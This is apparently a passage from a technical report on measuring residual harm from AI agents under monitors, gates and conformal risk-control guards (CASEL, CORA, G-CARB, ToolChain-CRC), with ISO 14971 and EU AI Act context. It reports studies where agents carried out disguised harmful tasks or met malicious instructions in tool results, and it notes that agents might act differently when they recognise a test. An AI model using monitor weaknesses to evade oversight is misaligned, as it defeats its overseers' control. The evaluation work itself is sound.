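- **Longer runs:** Over 40 steps, the share of runs that a retry gate left unchanged fell from 77% to 57%, and the range for its harm rate widened to between 4.3% and 47.3%. A stopping gate's estimate stayed at about 4%, or 7% if all unknown outcomes were harmful.
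- **Shared workspace:** When one agent took over another's work, the second broke the rules in 11.5% of runs. Testing it in a clean workspace gave 17.8%, while starting from the saved workspace gave just under 12%.
- **Announced gate:** Telling the agent about a stopping gate raised the share of runs that the gate stopped by seven percentage points, so a log from agents that did not know about it gave the wrong prediction.

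All the agents came from one model family, and none was trying to evade oversight. An agent might behave differently in a restored run if it recognized the run as a test, but Zhao and colleagues have not tested this.

### CASEL's assumed intervention effects

A simulation can test many combinations of interventions without putting anyone at risk, but the evaluator must supply their effects. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this for *CASEL*, a rule that decides how closely to check each action an agent proposes. For each type of intervention, they assume a factor for the share of errors that remains:

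| Intervention | Factor | Error left from an initial 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 20% |
| Automatic verification | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Trial in a sandbox | 0.15 | 3% |
| Human approval | 0.04 | 0.8% |

If an intervention causes no new errors, its factor is one minus its success rate. CASEL chooses the available intervention with the lowest value of

factor × probability of error × consequence + cost of the intervention

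The consequence is a number between 0 and 1, and the cost covers computing and interruptions to people. Suppose three actions each have a 20% probability of error. With the standard costs in the simulation, an action with a consequence of 0.05 goes ahead unchecked, because the cost of verification would exceed its benefit. A reversible change with a consequence of 0.4 goes to a sandbox, and an irreversible one with a consequence of 0.9 goes to a person.

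All of CASEL's results come from simulations of the agents' errors, their consequences and the effects of the interventions. With the same amount of computing, 7.0% of simulated runs contained a serious error with CASEL, compared with 14.8% with a rule that considered only the probability of error. A simpler rule that ranked actions by probability times consequence did slightly better, at 5.8%, but sent 45% more actions to people for approval. When CASEL could use only automatic verification, 15.5% of runs contained a serious error. This increase is expected because the simulation assumes that verification leaves ten times as many errors as human approval.

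Using one fixed factor for each intervention is a strong simplification, because a tired reviewer may miss more than 4% of errors and the factor can also depend on the cause of the error. In an additional test, Zhang and colleagues simulated requests that lacked necessary information. They assumed that verification and sandboxing could not correct the resulting errors, that human approval would remove half, and that asking the user a question would remove 95%. Allowing CASEL to ask questions reduced the share of runs with serious errors from 19.1% to 8.4%, but this benefit also depends on an assumed factor.

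Zhang and colleagues plan to estimate the factors from real outcomes on agent benchmarks but have not yet done so. When they halved the effectiveness of every intervention in their simulations, CASEL still did better than the rule that considered only the probability of error, but the share of runs with serious errors tripled from 7.0% to 21.0%.

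## Residual harm

In the invented deployment of 100,000 runs, staff prevent 80 of the 200 harms. Residual harm includes the 120 that still occur and some damage that staff cause by interrupting 1,996 runs that would have ended well.

Safety standards use a similar term, *residual risk*, for the risk that remains after control measures are in place. Residual risk is a forecast, while residual harm is the harm that occurs over some period. The two can differ a lot when a few large harms account for most of the total.

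### Where the remaining harm comes from

Suppose that 190 of the 200 harms are small and count as 1 unit each. The other ten count as 100 units each, for example because the agent deletes a whole database instead of a few records. Without the monitor, the total harm is 1,190 units. If only two of the 80 prevented harms are large, the interventions prevent 78 + 200 = 278 units, and 912 remain. Suppose also that each needless interruption adds 0.05 units of harm by delaying work, or about 100 units altogether.

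The next table divides the remainder by cause, assuming that the monitor missed five of the eight remaining large harms:

| Source of residual harm | Number | Large harms | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 40 harms | 5 | 535 |
| Alarm too late to act | 60 harms | 2 | 258 |
| Alarm in time, but harm not prevented | 20 harms | 1 | 119 |
| Needless interruptions | 1,996 runs | none | 100 |
| Total | | | 1,012 |

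A monitor with a recall of 80% therefore leaves 85% of the original harm. The result depends mostly on which harms staff prevent:

| Large harms among the 80 prevented | Residual harm | Share of the original harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,210 units | 102% |
| 2 | 1,012 units | 85% |
| 4 | 814 units | 68% |
| 10 | 220 units | 18% |

The false-alarm rate, recall and the intervention success rate are the same in all four rows because they give small and large harms equal weight. In the first row, the company would be better off without the monitor.

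These totals are calculated as if late alarms prevent no harm. If stopping the agent late halved the damage in those 60 runs, residual harm would fall to about 883 units, or 74% of the original. The totals also leave out the cost of reviewers' time, which the company should report separately because the company bears it, not the people harmed.

The company needs an estimate of untreated harm, for instance from random withholding, before it can claim any percentage. Even then, chance affects the comparison. If the next 100,000 runs carried exactly the same risks, the number of large harms would vary around eight with a standard deviation of about 2.8, so residual harm could easily be anywhere from about 450 to 1,570 units. A month with only 10,000 runs would have a 45% chance of no large harm. The month's total would then be about 21 units, although the expected value is 101. As with the rule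 of three, a month without large harms is weak evidence that the risk is low.

### Units of severity

Money is a convenient unit for measuring the harm from deleted records, because a company can add up the costs of restoring data, compensating customers and losing business. Counts such as records lost or hours of downtime need fewer assumptions but are harder to combine.

Many organizations instead rate severity from 1 to 5. Adding or multiplying these ratings can mislead, because they rank harms without measuring how much worse one is than another. If the company rated small harms 2 and large ones 4, a large harm would count twice as much as a small one instead of 100 times as much. The 120 remaining harms would then make up 61% of the original total, compared with 77% in the original units.

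There is no agreed way to weigh some harms against each other. Suppose one monitor fails to prevent 30 deletions and two leaks of medical data, and another fails to prevent ten deletions and four leaks. The first is better only if a leak is worse than ten deletions. Reporting this break-even point is more useful than reporting a single total, because readers can decide for themselves how bad a leak is. A company can also set a separate limit for each kind of harm, so that fewer deletions cannot compensate for an extra leak.

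Harm can also be partial, as when an agent stops halfway through a harmful task. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, measure this with a *Harm Progression Score*:

score = harmful steps executed / harmful steps in the task

Eight models received 375 harmful tasks in a simulated environment, often with the malicious purpose disguised. Average scores ranged from 0.132 for GPT-5-Mini to 0.789 for Qwen3-32B. GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct refused similar shares of the tasks, about 76% and 74%, but scored 0.137 and 0.242. If tasks refused at the outset count as zero, as the figures suggest, Qwen3-235B-Instruct carried out on average at least 86% of the harmful steps when it did not refuse, and GPT-5 at most 58%, a difference that the refusal rates alone do not show.

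The score gives every harmful step equal weight. Suppose a fraud has four harmful steps, and only the last one transfers money. An agent that stops after the third scores 0.75, although nobody has lost any money. Weighting each step by its severity would fix this, but somebody would have to choose the weights. A low score may also reflect incompetence. Ma and colleagues found that some agents appeared safer on longer tasks because they could not plan them.

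### The worst runs

An average can hide ruinous losses. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average loss in a chosen share of the worst cases. At the 95% level, it covers the worst 5%. The choice of level matters a great deal when harm is rare:

| Units per run | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all runs | 0.0119 | 0.0101 |
| CVaR at 95% (worst 5,000 runs) | 0.238 | 0.202 |
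| CVaR at 99.9% (worst 100 runs) | 10.9 | 8.9 |
| CVaR at 99.99% (worst 10 runs) | 100 | 80.2 |

The worst 5,000 runs contain all the harm, with or without the monitor. CVaR at 95% is therefore 20 times the average harm and adds no information. CVaR at 99.99% describes the large harms, but it depends on only ten runs, so chance can change it greatly.

Xu and colleagues, who derive losses from agents' actions by fixed rules, use CVaR to study how an insurer might cover such agents. Their unit is one episode of a particular customer's task, because the same action can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a bank. The insurer pays

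min(max(S − D, 0), C)

where S is the loss, D is the deductible and C is the limit of the policy, before any share that the customer agrees to bear. With a deductible of $1,000 and a limit of $50,000, a loss of $200,000 leads to a payment of $50,000. The customer bears the other $150,000, so insured losses can be much smaller than residual harm.

In a simulated set of customers, setting premiums from the agent's recorded actions reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per episode. This left conditional value at risk (CVaR) unchanged, because a premium moves a loss to the insurer without preventing it. On 1,000 real records of coding agents, intervening in the riskiest episodes reduced CVaR at 95% by 72%, to about $3,100. These interventions followed the cost-loss rule, applied to expected claims, and required review of 18.8% of episodes. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the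 same CVaR by reviewing 51.3%.

The dollar amounts come from scenarios based on public incidents. Xu and colleagues also calculate the benefit of an intervention from an assumed effect for each type of customer, much as CASEL does. The 72% reduction in harm is therefore modelled rather than measured.

Measuring CVaR run by run also misses harms that affect many runs at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a faulty model update raises the average loss per run from $1 to $101. The standard deviation of the average loss is then about $10, no matter how many runs the company has. An insurer cannot reduce this risk by adding customers if they all use the same model. An evaluator has to calculate CVaR for the total loss over a month or a year to capture this risk.

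### Conformal risk control

*Conformal risk control* lets an operator set a limit on harm and use data to choose the risk-score threshold, without assuming that the scores are calibrated. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents that operate a phone. One model scores the risk of each action the agent proposes, such as a tap. Actions that score at or below the threshold go ahead, while a second model examines the others and recommends asking the user, reconsidering or aborting.

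The operator sets the threshold from n labelled actions, called the calibration set. For a limit α, CORA selects the highest threshold τ that satisfies

(H(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where H(τ) is the number of harmful calibration actions that would go ahead at that threshold. The added 1 treats the next, unknown action as if it were harmful and went ahead. If the next action is exchangeable with the calibration actions, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, and the expected rate of harm is at most α.

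With 999 labelled actions and a limit of 1%, H can be at most 9. The operator sorts the harmful actions by score and puts the threshold just below the tenth-lowest score. If that score is 0.62, every action scoring less than 0.62 goes ahead. This calculation doesn't use the scores of the safe actions. The guarantee therefore holds even with a poor risk model, but the threshold blocks more safe actions.

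Even if H is zero, the left side of the formula is still 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 1% requires at least 99 calibration cases and a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999. The guarantee again holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so the true rate for a particular set can exceed the limit. By the rule of three, 99 cases without harm are still compatible with a rate of about 3%.

A limit only has an effect if it is below the untreated risk. In the invented deployment, 0.2% of runs end in harm, so the company could usually comply with a limit of 1% per run by letting every run continue, which would prevent no harm.

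### Harm per action and harm per run

The same record can give very different rates of harm, depending on whether harm is counted per action or per run. Suppose an agent proposes 50 actions in each of 100 runs. A guard blocks 1,000 of these 5,000 actions, and 40 of the 4,000 that go ahead are harmful. Those 40 are 1% of the actions that go ahead, but they occur in 30 different runs, which is 30% of all runs.

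| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per proposed action | 40 / 5,000 | 0.8% |
| Harm per executed action | 40 / 4,000 | 1% |
| Harm per run | 30 / 100 | 30% |

CORA's formula limits harm per proposed action. Feng and colleagues describe a 1% limit as ensuring that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but that is harm per executed action, or selective risk. A guard that blocked 90% of actions could meet the 1% limit while 10% of the actions it let through were harmful. The formula can't simply use selective risk instead, because its proof requires a loss that never falls as the threshold rises, and selective risk can fall when a higher threshold lets more safe actions through.

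Both rates are poor guides to harm over a long run. At 1% per proposed action, a run of 50 actions contains 0.5 harmful actions on average. If harm occurs independently across actions, 39% of runs contain at least one harmful action. A company that wants fewer than 1% of these runs to contain a harmful action could set the limit at 0.02% per action, but it would need at least 4,999 labelled actions.

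In a test on 1,075 actions with a harm limit of 5%, CORA let 967 go ahead, and 26 of them were harmful. That is 2.4% of proposed actions and 2.7% of executed ones, both within the limit. In a separate test of the second model at the same threshold, harm rose to 5.7% of proposed actions, above the limit. This corresponds to 61 harmful actions among the 1,003 that went ahead. If both tests used the same 1,075 actions, adding the second model increased the number of actions let through by 36 and the number of harmful ones by 35. The guarantee covers only the decision at the threshold, not what happens to an action after the guard blocks it.

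On 150 tasks designed to provoke harm, CORA had a higher reported harm rate than the unguarded AutoGLM agent per proposed action (4.37% vs. 3.58%) but a lower one per executed action (5.34% vs. 6.42%). CORA looks worse on the first measure partly because a larger share of its proposed actions was executed. The reported shares of actions executed don't quite fit these rates, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

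### G-CARB: a limit for the whole run

Calibrating on whole runs is a more direct way to limit harm per run. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) replays logged runs at each possible threshold and stops each run at the first action whose score exceeds that threshold. A run counts as harmful if any harm on a predefined list occurred before the stop, even if somebody repaired it later. *G-CARB* then applies the same formula as CORA to runs instead of actions.

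G-CARB also catches harms that are not visible in any single action. For example, an agent may read a private certificate, copy part of it into a note and later email the note to an outsider. Each step can look harmless, but together they leak the data. G-CARB traces the links between steps and gives the risk model only the earlier steps that are connected to the proposed action.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on 984 logged runs from each of two Qwen models. In these runs, the agents worked on ordinary tasks while some tool results contained malicious instructions. For comparison, they also calibrated a guard on the harmful share of executed actions:

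| Model and limit | Harmful share of actions, per-action guard | Runs with harm, per-action guard | Runs with harm, no guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 5% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 10% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3, 5% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3, 10% | 4.4% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

The per-action guard met its limit in all four cases, but in three of them it prevented no measurable harm. One harmful action in a run of 20 gives a rate of only 5%, because the rate also counts the harmless actions.

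With harm limited to 5% of runs, G-CARB reduced it to 3.5% for Qwen2.5 and 4.1% for Qwen3. But it stopped about half of the Qwen2.5 runs and about 99% of the Qwen3 runs. For Qwen2.5, the share of tasks that the agent completed without help fell from 44% to about 17%. Giving the risk model randomly chosen steps worked about as well as giving it the same number of steps chosen by tracing the links between them. Tracing helped only in test cases that Yu and colleagues had constructed for the purpose.

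Yu and colleagues have not checked their list of harms against independent labels. As in the AGENT-RISK tests of stopping gates, they also do not count harm that occurs after a run stops.

G-CARB's main measure counts only whether harm occurred, but conformal risk control can also limit severity if no single harm can exceed a known maximum. The formula then adds that maximum instead of 1. In the invented deployment, halving the number of harms would mean a limit of 0.1% of runs and at least 999 calibration runs. Halving the total severity would mean a limit of 0.00595 units per run. With a maximum harm of 100 units, this requires

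100 / (n + 1) ≤ 0.00595

or about 16,800 runs, even if none of them causes harm at the chosen threshold.

### When conditions change

The guarantee requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs. *Drift*, such as a new tool or a different mix of users, breaks this requirement. One remedy is to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble current use. If banking apps make up 5% of the calibration actions but 20% of current ones, each banking action counts four times. This works only if banking actions are as risky as before. Feng and colleagues do not claim that their weighted version always keeps the original guarantee.

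In *ToolChain-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) calculate how much the guarantee weakens. Their method scores each step of a run, combines the scores and weights past runs by their similarity to current ones. Under drift, the limit becomes

α + L × W

where W is the distance between the current runs and the weighted calibration runs, and L is the most that risk can change per unit of distance. This bound also holds only with a chosen probability, and the operator has to estimate both L and W. If the measure of distance ignores the feature that makes a new tool dangerous, the estimate will be too low.

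They tested the method on a simple system that retrieved passages from a public question-answering dataset and used a counting tool. Halfway through, they made retrieval harder and added more tasks that needed the tool. The target was 8%:

| Method | Failed tasks let through, as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|
| Calibrated on the final answer only | 35.5% |
| Calibrated on whole runs, no adjustment for drift | 22.9% |
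| ToolChain-CRC | 5.5% |

Calibrating on whole runs was therefore not enough once conditions had changed. ToolChain-CRC met the target, but by intervening on 86.4% of tasks. Opoku and Banahene define the 5.5% risk as a share of all tasks, including those on which the method intervened. It let the other 13.6% through, so the risk of failure for a user who received an answer was about 40% (5.5/13.6).

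In another test, the estimated allowance for drift and limited data was 67.5 percentage points. Adding this to the 8% target gives a limit of about 76%, which is too high to be reassuring. Actual harm was only 0.3%, mainly because the method intervened on nearly 98% of tasks. The allowance is more useful as a sign that the operator needs new calibration data than as a limit on harm. The experiments used simulated or scripted systems without a large language model, so they show how drift breaks a guarantee but not how often this happens in real deployments.

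### When residual risk is acceptable

No measurement can determine how much remaining risk is acceptable. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, sets out a procedure for deciding. It leaves the acceptable level to the manufacturer, who must set the criteria in advance. In outline, the manufacturer then takes the following steps:

1. Estimate each risk and compare it with the criteria.
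2. Reduce unacceptable risks, first through safer design, then through protective measures, and then through safety information and training.
3. Evaluate the residual risk and check whether the measures have created new risks.
4. If a residual risk is still unacceptable and further reduction is not practicable, decide whether the device's medical benefits outweigh it.
5. Judge the overall residual risk of the device against its benefits.
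6. Collect information once the device is in use, and revise the assessment if necessary.

The order of the measures in step 2 matters in the invented deployment. A monitor is a protective measure, so the company should first ask whether the agent needs permission to delete whole databases. If removing that permission prevents all ten large harms, only 190 units of harm remain, even without the monitor. Keeping the monitor would then prevent 78 small harms but add about 100 units through needless interruptions, bringing the total to about 212. In step 3, the company would find that the monitor now does more harm than good, at least until the company raises its threshold.

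Article 9 of the EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems. Providers must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. They must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then use controls, information and training for what remains. The residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must both be "judged to be acceptable". The Act sets no numerical limit, and Article 9 doesn't explicitly require weighing residual risk against benefits. Including fundamental rights also makes a single unit of severity harder to defend, because it would have to measure discrimination on the same scale as physical injury.

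Article 9 also requires tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined in advance. A conformal limit such as "harm in at most 1% of runs" has the right form for such a threshold, but it covers only the frequency of harm, while the Act, like ISO 14971, defines risk by both probability and severity. The provider would also have to show that current use still resembles the calibration data.

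These duties were due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an EU amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. An agent that only maintains customer records would probably not count as high-risk, so its operator would have to set its own criteria for acceptable harm.
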